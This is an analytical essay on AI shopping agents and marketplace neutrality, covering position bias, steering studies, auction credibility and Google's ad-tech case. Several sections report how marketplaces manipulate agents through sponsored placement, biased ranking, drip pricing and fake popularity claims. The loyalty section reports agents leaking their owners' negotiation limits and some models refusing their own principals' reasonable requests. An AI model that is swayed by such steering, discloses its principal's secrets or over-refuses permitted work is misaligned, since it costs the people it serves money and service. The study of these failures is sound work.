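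Affonso concludes that the platform's ranking determines whether the sellers' tactics do harm. When the platform ranks by quality, tuned descriptions help buyers because they draw the agent even more strongly to good products. Affonso attributes this to better sellers' higher margins, which let them invest more in their descriptions, but tuning costs nothing in the payoffs he gives. A simpler explanation is that the formula makes tuning more effective near the top of the page, where a ranking by quality puts the best products.

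A further test fixed the weight on bids and let only the sellers learn. Their tactics raised consumer surplus by 7% to 9% at every weight from 0 to 0.67, but cut it by 69.2% at a weight of 1, where the ranking ignored quality. This narrows the claim about ranking, because in this model the sellers' tactics did not reduce consumer surplus when at least a third of the ranking was based on quality. A marketplace that wants its customers to return has some reason to give quality that much weight.

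### How far to trust the simulation

Quality and price have little effect on which seller the agent in this market chooses. They separate the best and worst sellers by only 0.054 in the agent's score, while first place adds 1.30. Removing only the biases would make the choice almost random and give a consumer surplus of about 0.14, less than the 0.191 that buyers get when the platform and the sellers both exploit them.

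The agent's biases therefore make the fair baseline good. An honest platform puts the best product first and gives it the badge, and the agent, which can barely judge products for itself, follows the platform's choice. The fall of 37.1% measures what buyers lose when an agent relies on a ranking that stops being honest. Making the agent indifferent to position would not remove this danger unless the agent also became better at judging products. Affonso reports that an agent without biases removes nearly all of the extra harm from joint learning, but this does not show how well such an agent serves its buyer.

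Real agents pay much more attention to price than Affonso's formula assumes. In the formula, the gap between the highest and lowest price changes the score by 0.05, while by the ACES estimates it would change Claude Sonnet 4's score by about 0.69. Affonso took the size of the position effect from ACES and describes the three models as similar, but Gemini 2.5 Flash had a much weaker preference for the top row than the other two. When he tripled the agent's weight on quality, the extra harm from joint learning fell from 19.7 percentage points to 10.6.

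The result when only the platform learns is hard to interpret. As the paper describes the payoffs, the platform earns money only from the winner's bid. Sellers bid nothing in this condition, so the platform earns zero whatever it does, and it is unclear what it could have learned. If the 27.0% loss reflects arbitrary choices, comparing it with 17.4% has little meaning. The overall fall when both sides learn doesn't depend on this comparison.

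The pattern is not collusion if, as Affonso says, neither side responds to the other. The programs could in principle respond to each other, because their tables record the amount of recent tuning and bidding. But the effect also appears with Exp3, a learning method that keeps no such record in its standard form, so it does not seem to depend on these responses.

### Whether newer agents still favour the top of the list

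For capable models choosing from a short list, position now seems to be little more than a tie-breaker. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports that agents still prefer the first of two equally priced products, but that for price-sensitive models first place is worth at most 3.2% of the price. In the worked market, such an agent would pay up to about 10.32 for the first offer when the other costs 10, far less than 16. First place was worth 14.0% for GPT-4o mini and over 80% for two small models that largely ignored price.

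Other recent tests support this. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), reordering the options changed Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by one point on one task and two on another. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) finds that most of the tested models had less position bias than people doing the same task. Buyers who hand a short list to a good agent may therefore be harder to steer by position than buyers who read it themselves.

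Models behave differently with long lists. Given 160 options, most models in *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) concentrated their choices near the front of the list, especially the smaller models. The tasks involved research papers, trivia and medical records rather than shopping, but marketplaces also have long lists.

Some cues still influence agents where a product's position no longer does. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* reports that claims of popularity, such as a line about 50,000 units sold, reduced shopping accuracy by 18.5 to 24.5 percentage points across the models tested, including Gemini 3 Pro. Sellers can write such claims themselves, and a marketplace can choose which products to display sales figures for.

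### Offers that arrive first

When agents bargain by message, the order in which offers arrive can matter more than the order of the search results. Bansal and colleagues had buyers' agents choose among three identical businesses in a simulated market. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the business in each search position about equally often. But across the models tested, agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, and hardly ever the third. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always accepted the first offer without waiting for another.

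GPT-4.1 strongly preferred the top row in the ACES shop but not the top of this list. This may be because the agent had to buy straight from the page in ACES, whereas here it contacted businesses and then waited for their offers. Answering first may therefore have become the advantage, rather than being listed first.

The three businesses were identical, so a buyer lost nothing by taking the first offer, but it could lose money when offers differ. An operator that carries all the messages could deliver an offer at 16 one second before an offer at 10, and an agent that never waits would accept the higher price. The operator would not need to alter any ranking or label, and the only trace in a message log would be a short delay. Bansal and colleagues did not test such an operator.

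When the number of search results shown to those agents rose from 3 to 100, the total benefit to buyers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and instructing them to collect three offers before paying might remove much of the first-offer advantage.

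### Marketplaces designed to steer

*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on more recent models. It used nine imitation marketplaces, including a general shop, a food-delivery service and a site for short stays. An agent received a request, such as finding the cheapest laptop that met certain requirements, then searched, compared and bought. Every task had exactly one best product, and in the main set of 52 tasks the agent chose from about 70.

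Each marketplace came in two versions with the same products and prices. One was neutral, and the other used eight common sales techniques to favour a random set of products that never included the best one. The techniques included sponsored placement, biased ranking, scarcity warnings, preselected extras and drip pricing, which reveals part of the cost only late in the purchase. Across five model families, agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time in the neutral version and 17.3% in the steering version.

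The score of the strongest model in that comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol on low reasoning effort, fell from 91.0% to 53.8%. Li and colleagues also tested it in the general shop with one technique at a time. Its score there without steering was 100%.

| Technique in use | GPT-5.6 Sol (low effort) buys the best product |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Sponsored placement | 63.3% |
| Biased ranking | 75.0% |
| Drip pricing | 83.3% |
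| Any one of the other five | 90% to 98.3% |
| All eight | 51.7% |

The most harmful techniques control what the agent sees first and when it learns the price. Moving one inferior product into a sponsored place near the top raised its sales from 0 to 48 in 60 attempts. The agents had already looked at that product in 45 of the 60 attempts before the move, so the placement made them treat it as a better choice as well as bringing it to their attention.

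More reasoning helped a great deal. In the steering version of the general shop, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product in 90.0% of attempts on high effort, while older models such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 scored at or near zero on low effort. A buyer's protection may thus depend on how much computing the assistant's provider will pay for, which the buyer usually can't see.

Even high effort did not prevent steering when the catalogue was large. With 2,112 products on 88 pages, the same model found the best product in 90.0% of attempts in the neutral version and in none of 50 in the steering version. In all 50, it stopped on the first page and bought something that met the requirements. Position still matters for a strong model in a large catalogue because the model may compare the offers it sees well but never reach the others.

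The figures don't measure how much buyers would lose. An agent that bought the second-best laptop for a few dollars more would count as a failure, just like one that paid double. A real marketplace would also rarely use all eight techniques at once on a set of products that always excludes the best. But the neutral version rules out the simplest explanation for the failures, that the agents could not do the task.

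Li and colleagues also tested a procedure that makes the agent settle the buyer's objective before browsing and check its decision before paying. In the large catalogue, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 0% to 80.0%. A smaller model, GPT-5.6 Terra, improved from 11.7% to 66.7% on some of the standard tasks, while the open model Qwen3.5-27B reached only 4.2%. A capable model following a careful procedure can therefore avoid much of this steering, provided that whoever runs the agent wants it to.

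### Loyalty to the buyer

An agent that chooses well can still cost its buyer money by revealing too much. If a seller's agent learns that the buyer would pay 16, it has no reason to start by asking for 10. A human agent who disclosed this might breach a legal duty of loyalty, but for software the practical question is how often such disclosures happen.

*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested 13 models in conversations where the agent had private instructions from its principal and the other party pressed it for information or concessions. In one case, an agent was selling a used car for an owner who wanted $15,000 and would accept $12,000, but did not want the buyer to know that. The agent failed if it revealed the minimum, gave way under pressure or hinted that the owner was in a hurry. It also failed if it refused the owner's reasonable requests, since otherwise an agent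 that refused everything would get a perfect score.

Nine models failed in fewer than 20% of the conversations. Three failed in more than half, almost always by refusing things their own principal wanted. One was in between. When Li and Shi wrote new tasks, models from the group of nine revealed something they should have kept private in 18% of conversations. That rate is low for a single negotiation, but a seller's agent that talks to thousands of buyers' agents would learn many of their limits. AI judges did part of the scoring. Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate for customers.

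These conversations tested whether an agent resists the other side when its own operator takes no money from that side. In the case of the sponsored flights, the operator does take money, so a model could pass every one of these tests and still recommend the expensive airline.

Some evidence suggests that general assistants tend to favour buyers when nobody tells them otherwise. Tannenbaum (2026), in *ChatGPT Can't Sell*, searched for certain phrases in the first replies to 279 past requests for buying advice. About 23% contained a phrase that made a recommendation, and none contained one that would move a sale forward, such as an invitation to add something to the cart. In newer replies, GPT-5.4 used such sales phrases for none of 221 prompts that asked for a recommendation and for 7 of 42 that mentioned buying or booking.

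This is weak evidence of loyalty. A reply can steer a buyer without sales talk, by putting the sponsored product first or leaving out the cheaper one, and a count of phrases would miss both. Tannenbaum's company also has commercial ties to Javo, an AI sales agent whose makers would benefit if merchants believed that general assistants sell badly. The small penalty that agents in the ACES shop gave to sponsored products is more convincing because it is based on what the agents bought.

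Tannenbaum's small pilot is more informative about steering. He gave GPT-5 nano five invented shopping cases, once as a general assistant and once as a responsible sales representative. The sales version proposed a next step in all five cases and the assistant in two, but each made a clear and correct choice in only three. When one buyer thought they might outgrow an office within six months, the assistant described the trade-off without choosing, while the sales version recommended a 24-month contract. Five cases prove little by themselves, but the results are consistent with the flight experiments. The same model can serve the buyer or the seller depending on a few lines of instructions, which the operator writes and the buyer doesn't see.

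## What neutrality means and why intermediaries claim it

A buyer who can't read an assistant's instructions has to take the operator's word that the assistant isn't steering them. Operators of marketplaces, auctions and assistants often give this assurance by calling themselves neutral. The term covers at least four promises, and an intermediary can keep one while breaking another.

### Four promises

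Equal access means that anyone who meets the same conditions can join the market on the same terms. Google's shopping protocol makes this easy to check because a merchant only has to post a file on its own site. An application process like OpenAI's could be just as open, but only if the company admits everyone who qualifies.

Identity-blind rules produce the same result whoever the participants are. For example, a marketplace follows such a rule if it ranks offers by price, but not if it always puts its own brand first.

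An operator has no stake in who wins if it earns the same whichever seller makes the sale. The marketplace in the worked example has a small stake, because its commission is a share of the price.

Separate information means the operator does not use a participant's confidential information to help that participant's rivals or to compete with the participant itself. RealPage, the rent-software company, may have treated all its landlords alike, but it allegedly calculated each landlord's rent from other landlords' private records.

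A strictly neutral intermediary follows published rules that don't depend on who participants are or what they pay, and it has no stake in who wins. Neutral market infrastructure would need to meet this standard, but few companies that call themselves neutral claim to do so.

One way to test whether rules are identity-blind is to swap the names of two participants, leave their products, prices and delivery records unchanged, and run the rules again. For example, a marketplace might rank its own kettle, priced at 12, above an independent seller's identical kettle, priced at 10. If the kettle priced at 10 moves to the top when the names are swapped, the ranking depended on the seller's name.

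Ownership and payments to the operator have to move with the name. Otherwise, a marketplace could favour "goods stored in our warehouse" and still pass, even if everybody knows whose goods those are. Such a rule might have a good reason, since goods in that warehouse may arrive sooner. But the marketplace could then rank by delivery time directly, and an independent seller who delivers just as fast would get the same place.

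### Four hard cases

| Case | Equal access | Identity-blind rules | No stake in who wins | Separate information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud filter | Only for those who pass it | Yes, if it judges conduct | Yes, unless it spares sellers who pay more | Not strictly |
| Ranking by quality | Yes | Yes, if one measure applies to all | Depends on the fee | Depends on the data used |
| Sponsored slot open to all | Yes, for those who can afford it | Yes, if the highest bid always wins | No | Yes, if bids stay private |
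| Default choice | Yes, if changing it is easy | Depends on how the operator chose it | Depends on who pays for it | Usually |

A fraud filter has to exclude people, and it works better if some of its details stay secret. A fraudster who knows that the filter examines accounts less than 30 days old will wait until an account is older than that. The filter also works better if it pools private information, because a card stolen from one shop's customer may be used at another shop an hour later. Most participants would want the operator to warn the second shop. The promise to keep participants' information separate therefore makes more sense as a ban on using it to give one competitor an advantage over another than as a ban on using it at all.

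A ranking by quality can pass the name-swap test and still depend heavily on who chose the measure. If the operator measures quality by past sales, a newcomer with a better product starts at the bottom and may stay there because hardly anyone sees the product.

The sponsored slot is open to anyone, and if the highest bid wins, the result depends only on the bids, not on who makes them. But the operator earns more from a seller who can pay more, which in the worked market is the seller charging 16. The operator could remove its stake in who wins by charging a fixed fee and drawing lots among the applicants, though buyers might then see less relevant products.

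Defaults complicate neutrality because an operator often can't avoid having one. The default discount cap in the *Eturas* case applied to every travel agency, so swapping two agencies' names would have changed nothing. The cap still worked against the agencies' customers, so treating all sellers alike does not by itself protect buyers.

### Why effects cannot be neutral

No ranking, even a neutral one, can leave every seller as well off as it would have been without a ranking, because a list has to have an order and readers don't get to the end of it. Even GPT-5.6 Sol stopped at the first page of the large steering catalogue that Li, Epperson and colleagues built. Any order would have put 24 products on that page and left 2,088 off it.

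Ranking sellers by price favours those with low costs, ranking by quality favours those who make better goods, and alphabetical order favours those whose names come early in the alphabet. Even a random order, which looks fairer, moves sales from the sellers buyers would have preferred to the others. An operator therefore has to decide which sellers to help, and those at the bottom can truthfully say that the decision hurt them.

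So "our ranking has no favourites" can be a claim about the rules that produce the results and the interests of whoever wrote those rules, but not about the results themselves. Rules and interests are easier to check than results, although people can still dispute why the operator chose a published rule.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, attempts to define neutrality in *Credible Neutrality As A Guiding Principle* (2020). He starts with puzzles about what people resent. They may object when a government spends 5% of national income on particular projects or industries, yet accept the much larger transfers that result when the same government enforces property rights. They may object when the developers of a new digital currency give coins to people they have picked, yet accept that Bitcoin's rules have given coins worth billions of dollars to miners, who earn them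 by running computers for the network.

Buterin calls a mechanism credibly neutral if people can see from its design that it does not discriminate for or against specific people. Inevitable Ethereum's *credible neutrality* summarises the idea as treating everyone fairly, as far as this is possible in a complicated world. The mechanism must be neutral, and participants must also have grounds for believing that it is.

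The definition fits the name-swap test well. The Bitcoin example also shows its limits, since people with cheap electricity gain far more from mining than others do, even though the rules don't name them. The requirement that people can see the neutrality is hard for modern marketplaces to meet. People can quickly read a rule that ranks by price, but nobody can tell by inspecting a ranking model with a billion weights whether it favours its owner. The definition also leaves out the operator's interests. An exchange that openly sells its best place to the highest bidder could be credibly neutral in Buterin's sense and still earn more when the more expensive seller wins.

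### Why the claim pays, and why breaking it can pay more

An intermediary needs both buyers and sellers. Sellers join because buyers are there, and neither side wants to depend on an operator that might favour a competitor. A seller may hold back its best product or stay away if it suspects that the marketplace will study its sales and copy that product.

Claiming neutrality can also help an intermediary with regulators and courts. A regulator with limited staff will probably look first at companies that trade in their own markets, so a company that presents itself as only a meeting place may attract less attention. It can also more easily deny liability for what others do. European law exempts hosts from some liability for what users post, but the EU Court of Justice ruled in *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011) that a marketplace can lose this exemption if it helps to promote sellers' offers or optimise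 their presentation. The court said that such an operator had not taken a "neutral position" between the seller and potential buyers.

These benefits depend on participants believing the operator's claim to be neutral, and an operator that intends to cheat has the same reason to make that claim as an honest one. How the operator behaves later depends largely on how easily participants can leave.

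Suppose the marketplace in the worked example takes 100 a day when it ranks offers honestly. By quietly selling its top places it could take 130 from the same amount of trade. If a share s of the trade moves elsewhere as a result, the marketplace keeps

130 × (1 − s),

which is less than 100 only if s is above about 23%. A young marketplace with several competitors might lose half its trade and end up with 65. An established one might lose a tenth and keep 117, even if everyone knows what it is doing.

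Leaving a marketplace gets harder over time. A seller that leaves loses its reviews and sales history, along with access to the buyers' agents that are set up to order there. It may lose most of its customers if it leaves alone, even though all the sellers might do well elsewhere if they moved together. An operator may therefore have been honest for years because people could leave, so its record from that period is weak evidence of how it will behave once leaving is harder.

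Participants who can't see the cheating have no reason to leave, so it is important to know which kinds of market let an operator cheat unseen.

### The invented bid

In a sealed second-price auction, each bidder submits one private bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If the bids are 100 and 60, the winner should pay 60. But the auctioneer can invent a bid of 95 and collect 95. The winner can't tell, because a real rival might well have bid 95. If the auctioneer is selling for somebody else, it could pass on 60 and keep the other 35, and a seller who sees only that price wouldn't notice.

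This format is attractive because it is safe for honest bidders. A bidder's own bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays, so it can do no better than bid what the item is worth to it. Bidding lower would only risk losing an item it would have been glad to buy at the price. This suits an AI agent, which can bid its principal's limit without predicting its rivals' bids. But a dishonest auctioneer who sees an honest bid knows the most it can charge that bidder.

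Some auctioneers have used the bids they received to charge buyers more. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) quotes a Connecticut auctioneer who ran second-price auctions by mail. When an elderly customer who trusted the firm sent in some high bids, the auctioneer charged him his full bid on every lot, even where the next bid was far lower. The paper also quotes a 2017 trade report on online advertising, in which auctioneers raised the minimum price after the bids had come in. Buyers and websites could have caught them only by comparing data with each other.

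To study the problem in general, Akbarpour and Li imagine an auctioneer who telephones the bidders one at a time. Each bidder knows only what was said in its own calls, whether it won and what it paid. The auctioneer may break the rules only if what each bidder observes could also have happened under the rules. Akbarpour and Li call an auction credible if, under that restriction, the auctioneer earns at least as much by following the rules as by breaking them.

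Their main result is that a single-item auction that maximizes the seller's average revenue cannot be sealed, safe for honest bidders and credible all at once. Each familiar format has two of these three properties.

| Format | Sealed | Safe for honest bidders | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price: the winner pays its own bid | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price: the winner pays the next bid | Yes | Yes | No |
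| Ascending: the price rises until one bidder is left | No | Yes | Yes |

The first-price auction is credible because the winner knows it should pay its own bid, and the auctioneer would earn less by selling to a lower bidder. But a bidder that offered its full value would gain nothing from winning, so each bidder has to guess how far below that value it can bid without losing.

The reason an ascending auction is credible is less obvious, since the auctioneer can still pretend that a rival is bidding. Suppose each bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and an unsold item is worth nothing to the auctioneer. One of two bidders drops out at 60. The auctioneer can sell at 60 now, or keep an imaginary rival in the auction until the price reaches 70. The remaining bidder's value is between 60 and 100, so there is a one-in-four chance that this bidder quits before 70 and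 the item goes unsold. Pretending would therefore bring in 0.75 × 70 = 52.50 on average, less than the 60 from selling now. Pretending up to 80 would bring in only 40 on average.

Inventing a bid was safe in the sealed auction because the auctioneer had already read the bid of 100. In an ascending auction, the auctioneer never learns how high the winner would have gone, so an invented bid could lose the sale. Invented bids are still profitable at low prices, so the auction also needs a suitable minimum price. With these values the best minimum is 50, and above it the auctioneer earns more by staying honest.

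Akbarpour and Li don't recommend one auction format for every situation. Some advertising auctions last only milliseconds, which is too short for many rounds of bidding. AI agents buying office supplies could probably complete a hundred rounds in a few seconds, so an ascending auction may suit them better than it suits people.

### How far credibility goes

The result depends on several assumptions. If all bidders announce their bids publicly at the same moment, the auctioneer can't lie about them and the problem disappears. Cryptography can have a similar effect without exposing the bids too early. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) describes later work on "deferred-revelation" auctions, which combine safety for honest bidders, credibility and maximum revenue under certain conditions on bidders' values. The original version, by Ferreira and Weinberg, ran on a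 blockchain, and Chitra and colleagues extended it to any public broadcast channel.

In such an auction, each bidder first posts its bid in locked form, with a deposit, and unlocks it once all the bids are in. An auctioneer that wants a false bid of 95 must post it before knowing that somebody has bid 100. It could post false bids at many levels and unlock only the most useful one, but it would lose the deposits on the others.

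Akbarpour and Li assume that bidders know what the item is worth to the seller. Cheating is easier when only the seller knows its own cost, as in most shops, whose suppliers' prices are private. According to *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025), no sealed auction that maximizes revenue is then credible, not even the first-price auction. The best minimum price depends on the seller's cost, so a bidder who hears a high minimum can't tell whether the seller has high costs or has learned that someone is willing to pay a lot.

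Instead of lying about real bidders, a seller could plant fake ones, which would cost very little with AI agents. The two problems are closely related. *Shill-Proof Auctions* (2024) proves that any credible auction that maximizes revenue is also at least weakly shill-proof, meaning the seller can't gain on average by planting bids.

Intermediaries can also invent prices in ordinary shopping, much as they can invent bids in an auction. Akbarpour and Li describe a middleman who takes a 10% commission and relays a seller's price to a buyer, but can quote a higher price and keep the difference. In the worked market, a seller asks for 10 and the marketplace tells the buyer's agent 12. If the buyer accepts, the marketplace keeps 2 on top of its commission of 1, and neither agent sees anything unusual. Agents that can communicate only through the operator's server are in this position unless they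 have another way to compare prices.

### An intermediary between the bids and the seller

Credibility concerns an operator that breaks its own rules, but an intermediary can also do a great deal of damage openly. *Single-Item Auctions with a Monopolist Intermediary* (Liu, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) analyses a seller who runs an auction that bidders can reach only through one company. The work is partly motivated by new standards that let AI agents connect to services and pay for them, often through a platform.

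The intermediary sells the exclusive right to decide which bids reach the seller. Whoever buys that right will forward whichever bids win the item at the lowest price. Suppose the seller runs a second-price auction with a minimum price of 50, and two buyers are willing to pay 100 and 60. If both bids arrive, the seller receives 60. If the buyer willing to pay 100 holds the right, it forwards only its own bid and gets the item for 50. Liu and colleagues prove that this control turns any auction without an element of chance into, in effect, a fixed-price sale.

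The intermediary then adds its own charge. Suppose a single buyer's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the seller has no costs. Without an intermediary, the seller earns most by charging 50. An intermediary that sees this price earns most by charging another 25 for access.

| | Seller deals directly | Through the intermediary |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays in total | 50 | 75 |
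| Chance of a sale | 50% | 25% |
| Seller's average revenue | 25 | 12.50 |
| Intermediary's average revenue | 0 | 6.25 |

The seller loses twice as much as the intermediary gains, because half the sales no longer happen. The seller can't avoid this loss by changing its price, since 50 is still its best price. The loss can be far worse with other patterns of buyers' values. Liu and colleagues give an example in which the seller keeps an arbitrarily small fraction of what it could have earned alone. For a better-behaved class of patterns, a fixed price guarantees the seller at least a set fraction of what it could have earned alone.

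The order in which the parties commit also matters. In the example, the seller fixed its price and the intermediary responded. If the intermediary commits first, the seller can respond to its charges, but neither order is always better for either party. When both choose at the same time, both can end up much worse off than under either order.

The model gives the intermediary a complete monopoly, which few real companies have. It is relevant here because the bidders know every rule. If the buyers are similar, the intermediary would also pass the name-swap test, since it sells access to the highest bidder, whoever that is. It is still not neutral in the strict sense, because it earns its money by deciding who gets through.

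### Google's advertising exchange

The best-documented test of a large intermediary's claims comes from online advertising. When someone opens a web page, the site's owner (the publisher) can auction the advertising space while the page loads. Publishers use software called an ad server to choose which ad to show, and many use Google's, known as DFP. An ad exchange holds the auction. Google owns an exchange, AdX, and charges publishers a 20% fee on sales made through it. Google also runs tools that advertisers use to buy the space.

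In March 2019, Google announced that its exchange would move from second-price to first-price auctions. It told customers that all automated buyers would compete in the same auction and that it would not show one buyer's bid to another before the auction. Under Akbarpour and Li's result, Google was moving from a sealed-bid format in which the auctioneer can cheat undetected to one in which it can't. However, the auction format does not determine which exchange gets to bid, or when.

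Three of those rules became central to the US government's case. First Look gave AdX the chance to buy an ad space before rival exchanges could compete for it. Last Look let AdX see the best rival offer before settling its own. If a rival exchange offered $5.00 for a thousand views and an AdX buyer was willing to pay $8.00, AdX could win at $5.01. A buyer who couldn't see the rival offer might have bid $6.50. Unified Pricing Rules, which Google introduced in 2019, stopped publishers from setting a higher minimum price for AdX than for other exchanges.

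First Look and Last Look fail the name-swap test because a rival exchange in the same position did not get the same turn. Last Look also broke the promise of separate information. Unified Pricing Rules appeared even-handed because they required the same minimum price for every exchange, but they mainly protected the company that wrote them, since publishers wanted the freedom to set a higher minimum for AdX in particular.

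In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had broken American competition law by monopolising the markets for publishers' ad servers and for ad exchanges, and by tying the two products together. A publisher that wanted real-time bids from AdX, Google's exchange, had to use Google's ad server. Brinkema rejected the government's claim about a third market, for the networks through which advertisers buy space. According to National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case*, she also did not find that Google's purchases of DoubleClick and Admeld, from which it built much of this business, were anticompetitive on their own.

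Google disputes the finding about its publisher tools and says it will appeal. AdExchanger's *google is found guilty of operating an ad tech monopoly* (2025) reports that Lee-Anne Mulholland, Google's vice-president for regulatory affairs, said publishers have many options and choose Google because its tools are "simple, affordable and effective". Some publishers surely chose them for those reasons. But the tie weakens this defence, because a publisher that preferred a rival's ad server had to give up AdX's live bids to use it.

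The judge's main findings do not include Google inventing bids, but an accusation against Amazon comes closer to that. Marketing Brew's *Google won’t have to sell off ad exchange in ad-tech monopoly case* reports that the US Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in 2026, alleging that it had secretly inflated prices in its search advertising auctions. Amazon strongly disputes the claim, which remains an allegation.

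### Rules without a sale

Google and the government agreed on much of the remedy. In a May court filing, Google (2025) offered to send live AdX bids to rival ad servers, end Unified Pricing Rules, promise not to rebuild First Look or Last Look, and accept a trustee for three years. The government sought similar rules but also wanted Google to sell AdX, arguing that nobody could trust the company to run it fairly.

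Judge Brinkema refused to order a sale of AdX in September 2026. National Law Review's *Google Keeps AdX as Court Orders Behavioral Remedies in Ad-Tech Antitrust Case* quotes her as saying that a sale would be "incredibly messy and highly risky" and that "lack of trust alone" could not justify it. She also applied a legal standard that requires a significant causal link between the illegal conduct and the monopoly. The government had not shown one, partly because lawful advantages, such as a large base of advertisers, also helped explain Google's position.

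Her remedies fit the four promises unevenly.

| Promise | What Google must do |
|---|---|
| Equal access | Give rival ad servers AdX bids on the same terms as its own |
| Identity-blind rules | End the tie and First Look, and let publishers set different minimum prices for different exchanges |
| Separate information | End Last Look |
| No stake in who wins | Nothing: Google keeps both the ad server and the exchange |

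Google must also give publishers a data file for each ad it serves, listing the candidate prices, any adjustments and the reason the winner won. Publishers can obtain AdX's losing bids as well. They can then compare these records with those of buyers and other exchanges, which addresses the weakness that the 2017 trade report described. A monitor will have access to Google's source code, documents and staff.

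The rules will last six years, not the 15 that the government sought, according to The Indian Express' *Google should relax ad tech rules, appoint antitrust monitor, US judge finds*. The details depend on a final judgment, and the judge asked both sides to submit a proposal for it within 30 days of her ruling.

Ending Unified Pricing Rules might do more than the monitoring. The government's expert estimated that this alone would cut AdX's fee from 20% to about 16.6%, close to what rivals charge. On $100 of advertising, the publisher would keep an extra $3.40. If that estimate is right, publishers would gain from being free to charge AdX more, even without a change of ownership.

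Critics doubt that rules are enough while Google owns both products. Montoya (2026) argues in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech Business* that the ruling changes very little for Google's monopolies. Constantin (2026) points out in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* that the European Commission has taken a stricter view of the same conduct and says only a sale of part of Google's services would fix it. Google still earns more when AdX wins than when a rival does, so it has a reason to look for new advantages that the order does not name. Brinkema forbade Google to recreate the tie by other means, but enforcing that ban depends on someone detecting any attempt.

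Digiday's *Google avoided (yet another) breakup* suggests judging the remedies by what happens next in the market, such as whether publishers use more of Google's rivals and whether Google's market share falls. This measure is sensible but slow. If many publishers switch, that will show they can leave, and Google will have more to lose by favouring itself. If few do, it will be hard to tell whether they are content with Google's tools or still find them too difficult to leave.

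## The argument for neutral market infrastructure, premise by premise

Judge Brinkema's remedies leave Google with a stake in who wins its auctions and rely on rules and a monitor to keep it from acting on that stake. The case for neutral market infrastructure is that it would be better to remove the stake. As applied to AI agents, the argument has five premises:

1. Agents' trade has to pass through shared intermediaries.
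2. An intermediary with a stake in who wins can gain by siding with some participants.
3. Competition among intermediaries does not remove that gain.
4. Punishment after the fact comes too late or too rarely to remove it.
5. Infrastructure whose operator has no stake would remove the gain, and people can keep it that way.

The conclusion is that the layer agents share should be neutral.

This argument is a reconstruction, because nobody seems to have made the whole argument in this form. Its parts come mainly from three 2025 papers. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) contrasts agents that serve the company running a platform with "agent advocates" that serve only their users. It describes today's large platforms as self-serving intermediaries that largely determine what buyers and sellers can do, which supports the second and third premises.

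*The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues, 2025) describes two possible markets. In "agentic walled gardens", a few companies decide which agents may deal with each other. In an open "web of agents", any agent can trade with any other, much as any browser can open any website. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) warns that an economy of agents is emerging by accident and too fast for people to supervise. It argues for designing that economy deliberately, with open standards, proof of identity and audit trails.

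None of the three papers calls for an operator with strictly no stake. Kapoor and colleagues put most of their hope in loyal agents. Rothschild and colleagues work at Microsoft, and most of Tomašev's team works at Google. Both companies might run such markets themselves.

### Trade without a marketplace

If agents can write to any seller in ordinary language, they may not need a marketplace. Rothschild and colleagues think that easy enough communication could in principle make platforms such as Amazon and Expedia unnecessary. A buyer's agent would find a hotel's agent, bargain with it and book a room.

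People already bypass platforms for some purchases. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of guests who arrange a second stay directly with an Airbnb owner. They also note that eBay detects and prohibits users' attempts to exchange contact details. Some trade therefore passes through a platform only because the platform makes it hard to leave.

The first purchase is harder to make directly, because the guest has to learn that the flat exists. An agent looking for a kettle needs a list of shops, evidence that a shop is genuine, a way to pay and someone to turn to if the kettle never arrives. Rothschild and colleagues expect intermediaries to remain useful for these tasks, and Kapoor and colleagues accept that even loyal agents would depend on some matchmaking service. Whoever keeps the list has a lot of power, since a shop that isn't on it gets no enquiries.

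The premise is therefore true of a few shared services, but not of a marketplace that bundles them all with advertising, delivery and its own products. So the argument shows, at most, that those few services should be neutral.

### A marketplace that also sells

An assistant that earns 3 by sending a buyer to the offer at 16 gains from siding with a seller. A marketplace that sells its own products can gain in other ways. In *Retailer-led Marketplaces*, Shelegia and Hervas-Drane model a retailer that lets competitors sell through its online shop. The retailer uses its control of the shop to soften competition and learns about products from the other sellers.

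Structural separation would prevent this by barring whoever runs a market from trading in it. But *Should platforms be allowed to sell on their own marketplaces?* (Hagiu, Teh and Wright, 2022) models such a ban and shows that it can make consumers worse off, even if the marketplace would otherwise copy sellers' products and favour its own.

An example much simpler than their model shows one way a ban could do harm. An independent seller offers a kettle that buyers value at 20. Nobody else sells anything similar, so the seller charges 20 and buyers gain nothing by visiting the marketplace. The marketplace then adds its own plain kettle, which costs it 9 and is worth 15 to buyers. If it charges 10.56, buyers who choose the plain kettle gain 4.44, so the independent seller has to cut its price to about 15.56 to keep them. The marketplace has no reason to go below 10.56, because at that price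 it earns 1.56 whether it sells its own kettle or collects its 10% commission on the better one.

The marketplace earned 2 per sale when the better kettle cost 20, so it gains from adding its own kettle only if the lower price attracts about 29% more buyers. *Hybrid Platform Competition* (Li, Li and Luo, 2026) finds that competing platforms add their own products mainly to attract buyers, not to displace sellers. A ban on such products would raise the price in this example back to 20.

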